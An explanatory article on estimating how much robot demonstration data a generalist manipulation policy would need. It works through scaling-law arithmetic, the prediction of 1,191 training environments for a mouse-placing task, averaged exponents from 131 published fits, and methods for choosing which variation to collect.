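# How Much Robot Data Would a Generalist Manipulation Policy Need?

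## What is being estimated, and how a scaling law gives a data requirement

In robot manipulation, a machine handles physical objects, for example by lifting a cup, folding a towel, or pulling a charger out of a socket. Industrial robots have done this for decades by repeating fixed motions on parts that arrive in known positions. More recently, laboratories and companies have trained neural networks that take in camera images and output the robot's next motions. Such a network is called a policy. A generalist manipulation policy is a single network that carries out many handling tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places.

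Language models became general largely by training on enormous amounts of text that was already on the internet. No comparable store of recorded robot motion exists. Someone has to produce it, and an hour of data often takes an hour of work, so researchers and companies have tried to estimate in advance how much data a generalist policy would need. Their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Some of the disagreement is about robots, but much of it arises because people are estimating different things in different units.

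### What counts as a generalist

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses "general" only for models that work with novel scenes, objects, tasks or robots without having trained on them. This excludes the many large robot models that first need post-training, a second and smaller round of training for the particular room, task or robot. The definition is still broad, because a model needs to handle only one kind of novelty. It includes a towel-folding robot that works in a new house, and it would also include a robot that could handle anything.

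*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by a distribution of starting states, an instruction in words, and a function that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A new situation can differ from the original in what the camera sees, what the instruction says, or what the robot should do. If the original task is "put carrot on plate", a table of another colour changes only the image, "put the orange object on the plate" changes only the wording, and swapping the carrot for a zucchini changes the image, the wording and the correct motion. The taxonomy has 22 such axes, and each published test covers only some of them, so Gao and colleagues think it is often unclear how generalist the "generalist" policies are.

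A data estimate can have one of three targets. A policy that folds towels in any home must handle many different kitchens and towels, but only one task. A policy for many tasks in one factory works with the same benches and lighting every day, so its data must instead cover the range of tasks. A policy for any task anywhere needs data that covers both kinds of variety. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached success rates of about 90% on single tasks in new places with roughly 1,600 demonstrations per task. They did not study generalisation across tasks, because they believed it would require data from thousands of tasks. If little of what a policy learns on one task carried over to the next, the total data requirement would also grow by a factor of thousands. Nobody knows how much does carry over, and this is a large part of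 the uncertainty in the estimate.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* reports that people have built single-task general policies with as few as 1,000 demonstrations per task, while existing multi-task generalists, mostly proprietary, use at least 1,000 to 10,000 hours of data. These are only the amounts people used, so they don't show that less would have failed or that more would suffice.

A target also needs a success rate. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) notes that factories and homes often demand reliability of 99% or higher, whereas the best result from each of the 424 robot scaling studies it collected averaged 67%. An estimate of the data needed for a policy that works most of the time therefore doesn't apply to one that works 99 times in 100, even if the tasks are the same.

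### Imitation learning and its recordings

Most of the estimates assume imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A demonstration, or episode, is a recording of one attempt at a task, with camera images and the matching actions. During training, the policy network receives the images (and usually an instruction) and predicts the next short sequence of actions. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the predicted actions and the demonstrator's.

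Researchers can compute the same difference on demonstrations held out of training. This validation loss is easy to measure because no robot has to move, but it is a poor substitute for testing the policy on a robot. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often failed to track real-world performance. One plausible reason is that a small mistake moves the robot into a position that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is worse. "Error" on a chart may therefore mean a failure rate, the gap between a human tester's score and a perfect score, or the error in predicting recorded motions. A fall in one does not guarantee a fall in the others.

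One way to record demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer stores the robot's images and motions. The recording fits the robot exactly because it was recorded on that robot, but every hour of recording occupies a robot and an operator. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that 50 collectors at 13 institutions took a year to gather the 76,000 episodes (about 350 hours) in DROID, a shared dataset.

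A handheld gripper lets people collect demonstrations without a robot. The demonstrator carries a gripper fitted with a camera, and tracking software recovers the gripper's path. With one such device, three people collected 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours. The gripper's motion transfers directly to a robot with matching fingers, but the recording does not include arm motion, so someone still has to check that a given robot can reach the same positions.

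Head cameras are cheaper still, because they record people doing their ordinary chores. The video shows real contact with objects, but it contains no robot commands or forces, and human hands differ from robot grippers. Robots at work can also record their own attempts, including the slips and failures that careful human demonstrators seldom produce. The work then shifts to resetting the scene and judging whether each attempt succeeded. *Physical AI* cites a study in which, on some tasks, a few extra human demonstrations helped more than many autonomous episodes. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that most published scaling laws do not directly describe a deployed robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills.

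A generalist may not need to learn from demonstrations at all. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a group at Apple let a general-purpose AI model command robot arms directly, through software that supplied no grasping, pushing or placing skills. Without prior practice on the tasks, the model succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials across twelve tasks and three robots. According to the paper, strong policies trained on demonstrations fail 15 to 20 times as often. Twelve tasks are a small sample of everyday work, but if the result holds across more of them, the estimated hours of demonstrations would be a requirement of one training method, and general manipulation might not need them.

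### From a curve to a quantity of data

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. For data, Sartor and Thompson use this form:

error = (A/D)^α + floor

D is the amount of data. The exponent α sets how fast error falls as D grows, with a larger α meaning a faster fall. Some papers, including theirs, print α as a negative number, but only its size matters. A is a constant in the same units as D. When error is written as a fraction, A is the amount of data at which the first term equals 1, or total failure. The floor is the error that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

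The formula describes only part of a real learning curve. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides the curve into three regions. With very little data, a model learns little. With more data, error falls as a power law, which is a straight line of slope −α on log-log axes. Finally, the curve flattens at the floor, for instance because some examples are mislabeled.

Suppose for now that the floor is zero. With D₀ units of data the error is E₀ = (A/D₀)^α, and with D₁ units it is E₁ = (A/D₁)^α. Dividing the first equation by the second removes A:

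E₀/E₁ = (D₁/D₀)^α

Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives the data requirement:

D₁/D₀ = (E₀/E₁)^(1/α)

With α = 0.5 the power 1/α is 2. Halving the error takes 2² = 4 times the data, and going from 10% error to 1% takes 10² = 100 times. Smaller exponents are much less kind:

| Exponent α | Data to halve the error | Data to go from 10% to 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
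| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

A floor above zero raises all of these multiples, and puts any target below it out of reach.

The method was used in other fields before robotics. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) applied it to language, speech and image tasks. They asked experts what accuracy would be desirable in a product, then used fitted curves to calculate how much data would be needed to reach it. The targets were 1.4 to 3.9 times better than the best results at the time, and the curves predicted that reaching them would take 33 to 971 times more data. Speech recognition was at the low end of that range and character-level text prediction was at the high end, where error fell most slowly as data was added.

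### The four steps of an estimate

An estimate that ends in a date goes through four steps, whether or not its author lays them out:

1. Choose a target: which tasks, in which places, at what failure rate.
2. Extend a curve from the data in hand to that target.
3. Convert the curve's units into hours.
4. Divide the hours by a collection rate, the new hours of usable data that people record per week or year (with an allowance for growth in that rate).

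Extending the curve to estimate a data requirement is risky, because a small error in predicted accuracy can become a large error in the amount of data. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their model needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four different curve shapes to results from up to 600,000 images, and each predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6%. When used to predict how many images the model would need to reach 67%, the same curves missed by 120,000 to 310,000, even though they were extrapolating by a factor of only 1.5. Lucas and colleagues advise collecting data in as many as five rounds and refitting after each, which is sound advice unless the estimate is needed before collection starts.

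A robot result shows how far off a longer extrapolation can be. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports one model's success on unfamiliar manipulation tasks after training on four amounts of data: 17.1% with 300 hours, 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. When converted to failure rates, the first three points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an exponent of about 0.047. A forecaster who had only those points and assumed no floor on the failure rate would have calculated that 44.1% success needs about 1.4 million hours, rather than the 30,000 it took. Perhaps the three smaller training runs were still in the region where the power law does not yet apply, which the forecaster could not have known from those points alone.

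The curve may not follow a power law with a constant exponent. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several formulas relating error to computing power, rather than to data, for robot world models, which are networks that predict how a robot's actions will change a scene. A formula whose exponent changes with scale predicted the largest models' errors two to three times more closely than the standard power law did. It is not known whether the same holds for demonstrations, but a constant exponent is an assumption there too.

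Researchers estimate the data requirement in two ways. The first is to fit a scaling law to measured robot results and extrapolate. The second is an analogy with language models, which assumes that generality appeared at the amount of text and images used to train such a model, and calculates how long robots would need to record as much data. The analogy doesn't require a scaling curve for robots, but it depends more on how text and images are converted into an equivalent amount of robot data.

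### Environments, episodes, tokens and hours

Within a single dataset, episodes, frames and hours are easy to convert. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes a simulated training set of 3,500 episodes, which come to 1,859,602 camera frames or 20.66 hours, so an average episode lasts about 21 seconds and has 531 frames. That average may not hold for another dataset. In a comparison that *Physical AI* cites, an hour of head-camera recording yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, while an hour of teleoperation yielded 135. At those rates, ten thousand demonstrations would take about 7 hours of head-camera recording or 74 hours of teleoperation.

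Numbers of environments convert to hours even less well. Lin and colleagues found that policies improved with the number of different places and objects in the training data, while further demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. An hour in each of a thousand kitchens is therefore much more useful for training than a thousand hours in one kitchen. Tokens, the small pieces into which software splits text for a language model, are a poor measure for a different reason. An image has no natural division into words, so the number of tokens in an hour of robot video depends on the software that splits it.

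Hours from different sources cannot simply be added together either. *UniWAM* (2026) fits a scaling law in which D is the sum of robot hours and human-video hours, yet in the same experiments the human video began to help only once the training data reached 1,000 hours. So the value of an hour of human video, measured in robot hours, depended on how much data the model already had. Researchers have directly measured a few conversion ratios between data sources. On four tasks with closely matched simulated and real set-ups, fewer than 1,600 simulated samples were as useful as 200 real ones, a ratio below 8 to 1. *Physical AI* reports this ratio but warns against expecting it to hold elsewhere.

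## A single task: the prediction of 1,191 training environments

An estimate is easiest to check when it covers only one task, because it doesn't require guessing how much a policy carries over from one task to another. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which Lin and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025, makes such an estimate for a robot that picks up a computer mouse and puts it on a mouse pad. They trained in at most 32 environments, and predict that training in 1,191 would let the robot score 0.99 out of 1 with unfamiliar mice in unfamiliar places.

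### The experiments

The scaling curves come from two tasks. In Mouse Arrangement the robot grasps the mouse, sometimes nudging it straight first, and sets it on the pad facing forward. In Pour Water it picks up a drinks bottle, tips it over a mug and stands it on a red coaster. (The testers kept the cap on.)

People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers over the whole study, and about 90% were usable. For each task, Lin and colleagues ran three main experiments, using 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments that each had their own object. The predicted 1,191 is the number of combinations of this last kind, which the paper calls environment-object pairs. They collected 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair, then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these, with all or only a fraction of the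 demonstrations.

All the policies used Diffusion Policy, in which a network starts with a random sequence of actions and removes the noise in steps until the sequence is plausible. The network that processed the camera images was first trained on a large collection of images, then adjusted during the robot training.

Each policy then had 40 trials, spread over eight environments or objects absent from its training data. A human tester gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points, and the normalized score is the policy's total divided by the maximum possible. The tester ran the policies in shuffled order from identical starting positions, without knowing which was which. The study took more than 15,000 robot trials. Testing this way is slow, but the researchers trusted it more than prediction error as a measure of performance.

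### Why repetition stops helping

The raw scores in the paper's appendix allow a direct comparison between variety and repetition. The policy in each row below learned from about 450 demonstrations, and only the number of pairs they came from differs.

| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Score, Mouse Arrangement | Score, Pour Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 112 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
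| 8 | about 56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Mouse Arrangement, spreading the same recording effort over 32 pairs instead of 4 cut the score shortfall from 0.61 to 0.15. Recording eight times as many demonstrations in each of the 32 pairs reduced it further, but only to 0.08, and all of that gain came by about 56 demonstrations per pair. Doubling to 112 left the score slightly lower, which is probably noise.

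The limit is clearer in a larger set with 16 environments and four objects in each. The Mouse Arrangement score rose from 0.29 to 0.66 as demonstrations increased from 64 to 800, then fell to 0.63 at 6,400.

A likely explanation is that a policy must learn both the motion and which parts of the image don't matter. Another demonstration in the same kitchen helps with the motion, but it has the same worktop, light and mouse as the one before. Once the policy can do the task in that kitchen, most of its remaining failures elsewhere come from conditions that don't occur there.

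With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, which is the basis for the paper's rule of 50 demonstrations per pair. The paper limits this rule to tasks of similar difficulty and suggests that more dexterous tasks may need more demonstrations.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether collectors could travel less by bringing several objects to each environment. With a single environment, using four bottle-and-mug sets instead of one raised the Pour Water score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 environments it made no difference (0.74 with one set, 0.73 with four). They therefore recommend using as many environments as possible, with one new object in each.

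*π0.5* (2025) also supports the value of variety, with a rather different kind of robot, one that moves around homes as well as handling things. It trained versions of its model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct data samples for each. Performance rose steadily with the number of locations, so the benefit of new places seems to continue past 32, up to at least about a hundred.

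### Six fitted curves and one extrapolation

Lin and colleagues fitted a power law to each experiment, using all the valid demonstrations. The quantity on the left is the score shortfall, 1 minus the normalized score, and N is the number of training objects, environments or pairs. The last two columns follow from the fitted equations. Of the figures in the last column, only 1,191 appears in the paper.

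| Task | What N counts | Fitted shortfall | Increase in N that halves the shortfall | N for a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water | objects | 0.825 × N^(−0.703) | 2.7 times | about 530 |
| Pour Water | environments | 1.180 × N^(−0.844) | 2.3 times | about 285 |
| Pour Water | pairs | 1.068 × N^(−0.579) | 3.3 times | about 3,200 |
| Mouse Arrangement | objects | 0.826 × N^(−0.697) | 2.7 times | about 560 |
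| Mouse Arrangement | environments | 0.827 × N^(−0.466) | 4.4 times | about 13,000 |
| Mouse Arrangement | pairs | 1.263 × N^(−0.683) | 2.8 times | 1,191 |

The exponents run from 0.466 to 0.844, so these curves are fairly steep. The prediction for Mouse Arrangement comes from setting the shortfall to 0.01 and solving for N:

0.01 = 1.263 × N^(−0.683)

N = (1.263 / 0.01)^(1/0.683) ≈ 1,191

(The rounded coefficients give 1,193.) The smallest shortfall used to fit the curve was 0.079, measured with 32 pairs. The prediction extends the curve to an eighth of that shortfall and 37 times as many pairs.

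The other rows are a reason for caution. Handling the same mouse in new rooms is easier than handling new mice in new rooms, yet the fitted lines predict that the easier task needs about 13,000 environments and the harder one only 1,191. Varying the mice may also help a policy generalize to new rooms, but it is unlikely to reduce the number of environments needed by a factor of eleven. More probably, at least one of the two lines has the wrong slope.

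### The labour in 59,550 demonstrations

At 50 demonstrations each, 1,191 pairs come to 59,550 demonstrations. Lin and colleagues provide one way to estimate how long these would take to record. They tested their recipe on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with 32 pairs per task and 50 demonstrations per pair. Four people recorded all 3,200 demonstrations in one afternoon.

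If the afternoon lasted five hours, the team spent 20 person-hours and recorded 160 demonstrations per person-hour. At that rate, 59,550 demonstrations would take about 370 person-hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

This figure depends on several assumptions:

- An afternoon of four hours would make it about 300 person-hours, and one of six hours about 450.
- Placing a mouse has to take about as long as folding a towel or unplugging a charger.
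- Every demonstration has to be usable. If a tenth of them fail, as in the study as a whole, the total rises to about 410 person-hours.
- The collectors must find new places as quickly as they did that afternoon, when each task needed only 32. An extra quarter of an hour for each of 1,191 places would add about 300 person-hours, and somebody also has to supply 1,191 different mice and pads.
- Fifty demonstrations per pair must still be enough. The curve behind the prediction came from policies with about 111 valid demonstrations per pair. At that number the requirement is about 133,000 demonstrations, or 830 person-hours.

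The last assumption is more doubtful than it may seem. Performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations while the shortfall was still around 0.08. A gain of 0.01 from more demonstrations would have been too small to detect at that level, but at a score of 0.99 it would close the entire remaining shortfall.

Timings from *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provide a check on the recording speed. *RoboPocket* introduces a handheld gripper built around a smartphone and compares it with the kind of device that Lin's team used. Ten demonstrations of pouring seasoning took 8 minutes 34 seconds with the older device and 3 minutes 51 seconds with the new one. At those speeds, 59,550 demonstrations would take about 850 and 380 person-hours, respectively.

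Taken one at a time, these assumptions give an estimate of between 300 and 850 hours of labour, less than half a year's work for one person. The recordings would be shorter, since people also have to reset the scene. Even a score of 0.99 on a single task would therefore be feasible if the curve held.

### How far the number can move

Each fit has six points. A standard 95% interval for the exponent on Mouse Arrangement pairs runs from about 0.35 to 1.02. Pivoting the line around the middle of the data to those two slopes gives a requirement between 200 and about 220,000 pairs. The 95% interval is itself a little too narrow, because it treats the six points as independent even though the larger training sets contained the smaller ones.

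The points don't lie on a straight line either. With one pair, the fitted equation gives a shortfall of 1.26, although a shortfall can't exceed 1. With 32 pairs it gives 0.118, but the measured shortfall was 0.079. The shortfall fell faster at the end of the range than at the beginning. Leaving out the single-pair policy, which scored only 0.125, lowers the prediction from 1,191 pairs to about 510, and fitting only the last three points lowers it to about 175. Perhaps the first policies had too little data to be on the power-law part of the curve, in which case 1,191 is too high, but three points are weak evidence for this.

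An error floor would push the number the other way. The authors acknowledged that there may be one, but left it out of the formula because six points could not justify fitting a third parameter. That is a sensible statistical choice. It also amounts to assuming a floor of zero, and a target of 0.99 is very sensitive to this. With a floor of 0.005, the equation becomes

0.01 = 1.263 × N^(−0.683) + 0.005

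Only 0.005 of the permitted shortfall is now left for the part that data can reduce, so

N = (1.263 / 0.005)^(1/0.683) ≈ 3,300

| Error floor (score shortfall) | Pairs for a score of 0.99 | Demonstrations at 50 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,191 | 59,550 |
| 0.005 | about 3,300 | about 165,000 |
| 0.009 | about 35,000 | about 1.7 million |
| 0.01 | unreachable | unreachable |

With a floor of 0.01, the data-dependent part would have to be zero, which no finite number of pairs can achieve. These rows keep the other two coefficients fixed. Refitting the six scores with a floor of 0.005 makes the exponent slightly larger and gives about 2,800 pairs instead of 3,300, so the conclusion barely changes.

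Mouse Arrangement is scored out of 6 points per trial, so a shortfall of 0.01 is 0.06 points per trial, or about one lost point in every 17 trials. A robot would be at this floor if it left the mouse hanging over the edge of the pad once every 17 trials and otherwise did everything perfectly. Such a floor could exist because the gripper's tracking adds small errors to the demonstrations, as Lin and colleagues point out, and more demonstrations of the same kind might not remove their effect. The lowest shortfall any policy reached in these pair experiments was 0.067, so we can't tell from the data whether there is a floor of 0.01 or no floor.

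The prediction would be hard to confirm for the same reason. A policy that scores 0.99 over 40 trials loses between two and three points out of 240, and it could lose that many by dropping a mouse early in a single trial.

A score of 0.99 also isn't a success rate of 99%. These are the results for the four tasks with 32 pairs:

| Task | Normalized score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pour Water | 0.922 | 85% |
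| Mouse Arrangement | 0.933 | 92.5% |
| Fold Towels | 0.950 | 87.5% |
| Unplug Charger | 0.887 | 90% |

Unplugging the charger had the lowest score of the four tasks but a higher success rate than folding towels, which had the highest score. This can happen because losing a point makes a trial fail in some steps but not in others. In Mouse Arrangement, a trial counts as a success if the robot gets all 3 points for picking up the mouse and at least 2 for placing it. At the predicted score of 0.99, the robot would lose an average of 0.06 points per trial. If it lost all of them while placing the mouse, and never more than one in a trial, every trial would still succeed. If it lost all of them while grasping, again never more than one in a trial, 6% of trials would fail. The predicted score is therefore compatible with any success rate from 94% to 100%.

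The averages also hide large differences between test environments. Pour Water succeeded in 34 of 40 trials overall, but in only two of five in one of the eight environments.

The estimate also depends on the model as much as on the task. On Pour Water, replacing a small image network with a large one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90 with no new robot data. According to the fitted curve, the same improvement would otherwise require about eight times as many pairs. Without earlier training on images, the large network scored only 0.03. Most of the policy's visual knowledge did not come from the 32 environments, so a better image network might bring the requirement well below 1,191.

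### Later evidence

Lin and colleagues left verifying their prediction to future work. Later studies have tested parts of the result, but with far fewer than 1,191 pairs.

The closest study to a replication is *RoboPocket*, in which Fang and colleagues repeated Mouse Arrangement with their own gripper and a different robot arm, using 1,600 demonstrations from 64 environment-object pairs. Performance in unfamiliar settings again improved with the number of pairs, closely following a power law (correlations of −0.962 and −0.882). This makes it less likely that the original trend was specific to one laboratory's equipment. But 64 pairs is only one doubling beyond 32, and reaching 1,191 would take about four more.

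In a second study, *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained policies that receive a picture with a box drawn around the object to handle. They recorded 6,400 demonstrations of four tasks, including pouring water and throwing away a named piece of rubbish. As they added more kinds of objects, performance in new environments with new objects improved by less and less, approaching an upper limit. The resulting policies succeeded about 85% of the time in cluttered scenes.

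If that limit applied to mice and mouse pads, a score of 0.99 could be out of reach, but it is too early to conclude that, for two reasons. Each task had only four training environments, so the ceiling may come from having too few, as Lin's results would suggest. Part of the score also rewards speed, so a robot that always succeeded but worked slowly would still score below 1. Wu and colleagues show that a ceiling can appear within the range that people test, but not where it would be with a thousand environments.

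Larger datasets have not settled the matter, because they have grown mainly in hours. *RDT2* (2026) used about 10,000 hours of handheld-device recordings, far more than the Mouse Arrangement prediction requires, but they came from just over 100 homes. Each home has several rooms, so the number of environments in Lin's sense is larger, but the data also cover many tasks, and any one task may not appear in every room.

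### Choosing which variation to collect

Rooms differ in lighting, tables, clutter and much else, but a count of environments treats each new room as equally useful. Lin and colleagues varied all of these features together because a robot in someone's home meets them together. As a result, a data collector cannot learn from their curves which differences mattered. If most failures came from unusual lighting, for example, it might be enough to change the lamps instead of finding new rooms.

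Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, developed a way to find out. They consider eight factors. Five are visual: table texture, lighting, camera position, distracting objects and background. The other three are the height of the table and the starting positions of the object and the robot. The collector first records a modest dataset in which each demonstration varies only one factor. The procedure then goes as follows:

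1. Remove all the demonstrations that vary one factor, say lighting.
2. Put them back in portions, train a policy at each of about four sizes, and measure its success under conditions it hasn't seen.
3. Fit a power law to the results, and extend it to estimate the success rate after K further lighting demonstrations.
4. Do the same for the other factors, and spend the budget where the predicted gain per demonstration is largest.

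The fitted curve has the form

success = 1 − a × (n + R)^(−α)

where n is the number of lighting demonstrations, R is the number of all the others, and a and α are fitted. To save effort, Zha and colleagues usually group the factors in twos, so that eight factors need only four curves.

They compared this with three simpler strategies, including collecting equal numbers of demonstrations for every factor and collecting them all for the factor with the lowest success rate. Across five simulated tasks, with 100 extra demonstrations, using the curves gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% for equal collection and 58.5% for the best of the three alternatives. These averages are fairly reliable because each policy was tested in roughly 4,000 simulated trials. On real robots the reported advantage was as large as 26%, but each policy had only about 15 trials, so one trial changes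 the success rate by nearly 7 percentage points.

Spreading new demonstrations over all the factors can work better than concentrating them on one group. In a simulated pick-and-place task where all the factors mattered about equally, spreading 20 new demonstrations over them gave 67.5% success, against 62.0% for putting them all into the top group.

The procedure is meant to save labour but requires many robot tests, so Zha and colleagues also tried a version without them. It compares the network's internal representation of the first image in each training demonstration with its representation of images from the target setting. If the target images are unlike any in the training data by this measure, more data of that kind should help. This version chose data about as well as the one based on measured success.

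*RoboPocket* targets the failures more directly. Its phone screen shows the path that the current policy would take, and the user records a correction wherever the path looks wrong. Fang and colleagues report that such corrections were up to twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations. Variety also helped. In three of the four rooms, the policy scored 0.93 with 48 corrections from all four rooms and 0.87 with 48 corrections from the fourth room alone.

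Both methods could lower the number of demonstrations a task needs, but neither has produced a replacement for the figure of 1,191 training environments. Like the curves they would replace, the factored curves have no error floor, but they have been extrapolated much less far. In a real-world task, putting a mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to between 0 and 60 demonstrations of a factor pair correctly predicted the results at 80 and 160. The predictions were less precise for larger budgets, and the factored-curve paper suggests retesting the policy as data come in before deciding what to record next.

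## Average exponents from 131 published data-scaling results

The prediction of 1,191 environments depends on one exponent, which one team measured on one task. For most tasks nobody has measured an exponent, but an average exponent can still give a rough data requirement. Sartor and Thompson looked for typical values in 327 papers on large robot models and on language models used in robotics, collecting the experiments that showed how success rates changed with more data. Cutting failures from 10% to 1% takes thousands of times more data at their mean exponent, and millions of times more at their mean for unfamiliar conditions.

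### Collecting the curves

Only 13% of the papers varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power and reported the effect on success. Sartor and Thompson found 275 experiments that varied the amount of data, in 26 papers. Nearly half had only two data points, and fitting a power law with an error floor requires at least three. Excluding these left 147 experiments in 20 papers.

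The researchers fitted a separate curve to each experiment, using the failure rate as the error. They discarded exponents above 1 and those below 0, which would mean that the robot got worse with more data. The remaining 131 exponents had a mean of 0.276 (95% interval 0.236 to 0.317) and a median of 0.217. The mean was 0.389 for tests in conditions that the training data covered and 0.155 for tests in unfamiliar conditions.

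Some papers count demonstrations and others count images, frames or tokens, so their results can't share one chart. Separate curves avoid this problem because each exponent describes the effect of increasing the data by some factor, and doubling the episodes in a dataset also roughly doubles its frames. The exponents can therefore be averaged across papers. An average exponent gives only a multiplier, so an estimate in hours also requires knowing how many hours of data produced the current failure rate.

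Sartor and Thompson point out that performance improves faster with data in robotics than in language modelling, but robots don't necessarily need less data to become general. A robot's failure rate has to fall a long way before it can work unsupervised in a kitchen. The best-known language exponent, 0.076, describes the error in predicting text. Halving that error would take about 9,000 times the data, but language models became very useful with much smaller reductions.

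### Doubling performance with 24.39 times the data

According to Sartor and Thompson, doubling a robot's performance takes 24.39 times as much data. The number comes from the median exponent:

2^(1/0.217) ≈ 24.39

This is the data needed to halve the failure rate when the error floor is zero. For example, a robot's failure rate would fall from 40% to 20%, and its success rate would rise from 60% to 80%. A 60% success rate can't double because it can't exceed 100%. For success rates of 50% or less, the amount of data needed to double the rate depends on where it starts. At the same exponent, going from 10% to 20% takes 1.7 times as much data, and going from 45% to 90% takes about 2,600 times as much.

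The calculation also leaves out the floor, although the equation that Sartor and Thompson fitted has one. The experiment with the median exponent shows how much this matters, because its own fitted floor is a failure rate of 20.34%. Suppose a robot on that curve fails 60% of the time. To get to 30%, the part of the error that data can reduce must fall from 39.66 to 9.66 percentage points:

(39.66/9.66)^(1/0.217) ≈ 670

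So halving the failure rate takes about 670 times the data instead of 24. If the robot starts at a 40% failure rate, no amount of data will halve it, since 20% is below the floor.

### From 10% failures to 1%

For a robot that is already fairly good, it is more useful to ask how much data it takes to remove nine out of ten failures. If the failure rate approaches zero as data grows, this takes 10^(1/α) times as much data, where α is the scaling exponent.

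| Exponent α | Where it comes from | Data to halve failures | Data to go from 10% to 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.389 | mean, familiar conditions | 5.9 times | about 370 times |
| 0.276 | mean, all 131 fits | 12 times | about 4,200 times |
| 0.217 | median, all 131 fits | 24 times | about 41,000 times |
| 0.155 | mean, unfamiliar conditions | 88 times | about 2.8 million times |

If a policy reached 10% failures with 1,000 hours of data, it would need 370,000 hours at the first row's exponent and 2.8 billion hours at the last row's. Starting from 10% failures is optimistic, since the average best result is 67% success. At the median exponent, a robot with that success rate would need about 245 times the data to get down to 10% failures.

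The multipliers differ so much because each is ten raised to the power 1/α, which is about 2.6 for an exponent of 0.389 and 6.5 for 0.155. Small exponents are also more sensitive to small errors. If the true exponent is 0.01 lower than the estimate, the multiplier at 0.389 rises by 17%, while the one at 0.155 almost triples. Sampling error alone therefore leaves a wide range. The 95% interval for the overall mean exponent is 0.236 to 0.317, which corresponds to 17,000 times the data at the low end and 1,400 times at the high end.

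A multiplier calculated from the average exponent also differs from the average multiplier. For example, two tasks with exponents of 0.1 and 0.5 have an average exponent of 0.3, which gives a multiplier of about 2,200. But the first task needs 10 billion times the data and the second needs 100 times, so the average multiplier is about 5 billion. Collecting 2,200 times the data for each task would provide far too little for the first and about 22 times what the second needs.

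In the full set of fits, the average multiplier would be meaningless because seven of the 131 exponents round to 0.01, which implies multipliers of around 10^100 that would dominate the average. The median avoids this problem, and if every floor were zero, the median experiment would need about 41,000 times the data. The spread is still huge, since the middle half of the exponents runs from about 0.10 to 0.40, or from 10 billion times the data down to about 320.

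### Floors that don't make sense

The floors in these equations are a bigger problem than the spread. Of the 131 fitted floors, 35 are failure rates above 1%, so those equations never reach 1% and the correct multiplier is infinite. Another 92 floors are negative, so those equations predict a failure rate below zero with enough data. Only four floors are between 0 and 1%, where the equation can reach 1% and never predicts a negative failure rate.

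Negative floors change the meaning of the exponent. One of the curves comes from a 2022 paper on R3M, a network that learns visual features for robots. It has an exponent of 0.10 and a floor of −54.9%. To go from 10% failures to 1% on this curve, the data-dependent part has to fall only from 64.9 to 55.9 percentage points:

(64.9/55.9)^(1/0.10) ≈ 4.5

The fitted equation implies a need for four or five times the data. Keeping the same exponent but setting the floor to zero raises that to 10 billion times. Neither estimate deserves much trust, since the lower one depends on a curve that falls toward a negative failure rate, which is impossible. But the exponent and the floor have to be interpreted together, because a small exponent with a very negative floor can fit the same few points about as well as a larger exponent with a floor of zero. Averaging the exponents without their floors is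 therefore risky.

Refitting all the curves with a floor of zero would raise the exponents of the 92 with negative floors and lower the exponents of the others. Negative floors are more than twice as common as positive ones, so the multipliers in the table may well be too high for the typical experiment. They are too low for the 35 with floors above 1%, unless those floors are also artefacts of fitting a curve to very few points.

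### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

A generalist policy has to work in unfamiliar conditions, so 0.155 is the most relevant of the averages, but it is also one of the least well supported. It is based on 27 fits, and the average for familiar conditions is based on 15. An earlier version of the study, which covered 198 papers and gave the same two averages, lists the source of each fit. All 15 familiar fits and 26 of the 27 unfamiliar ones come from a single 2022 paper by Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox on a manipulation system called CLIPort.

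Data plausibly help less in unfamiliar conditions, because another demonstration of a known object teaches a robot little about an unknown one. But the estimated size of the gap comes almost entirely from one system. Even if we treat each fit as independent evidence, the 95% interval for the mean exponent in unfamiliar conditions runs from 0.10 to 0.21. At those exponents, cutting failures from 10% to 1% takes between 58,000 and 10 billion times as much data.

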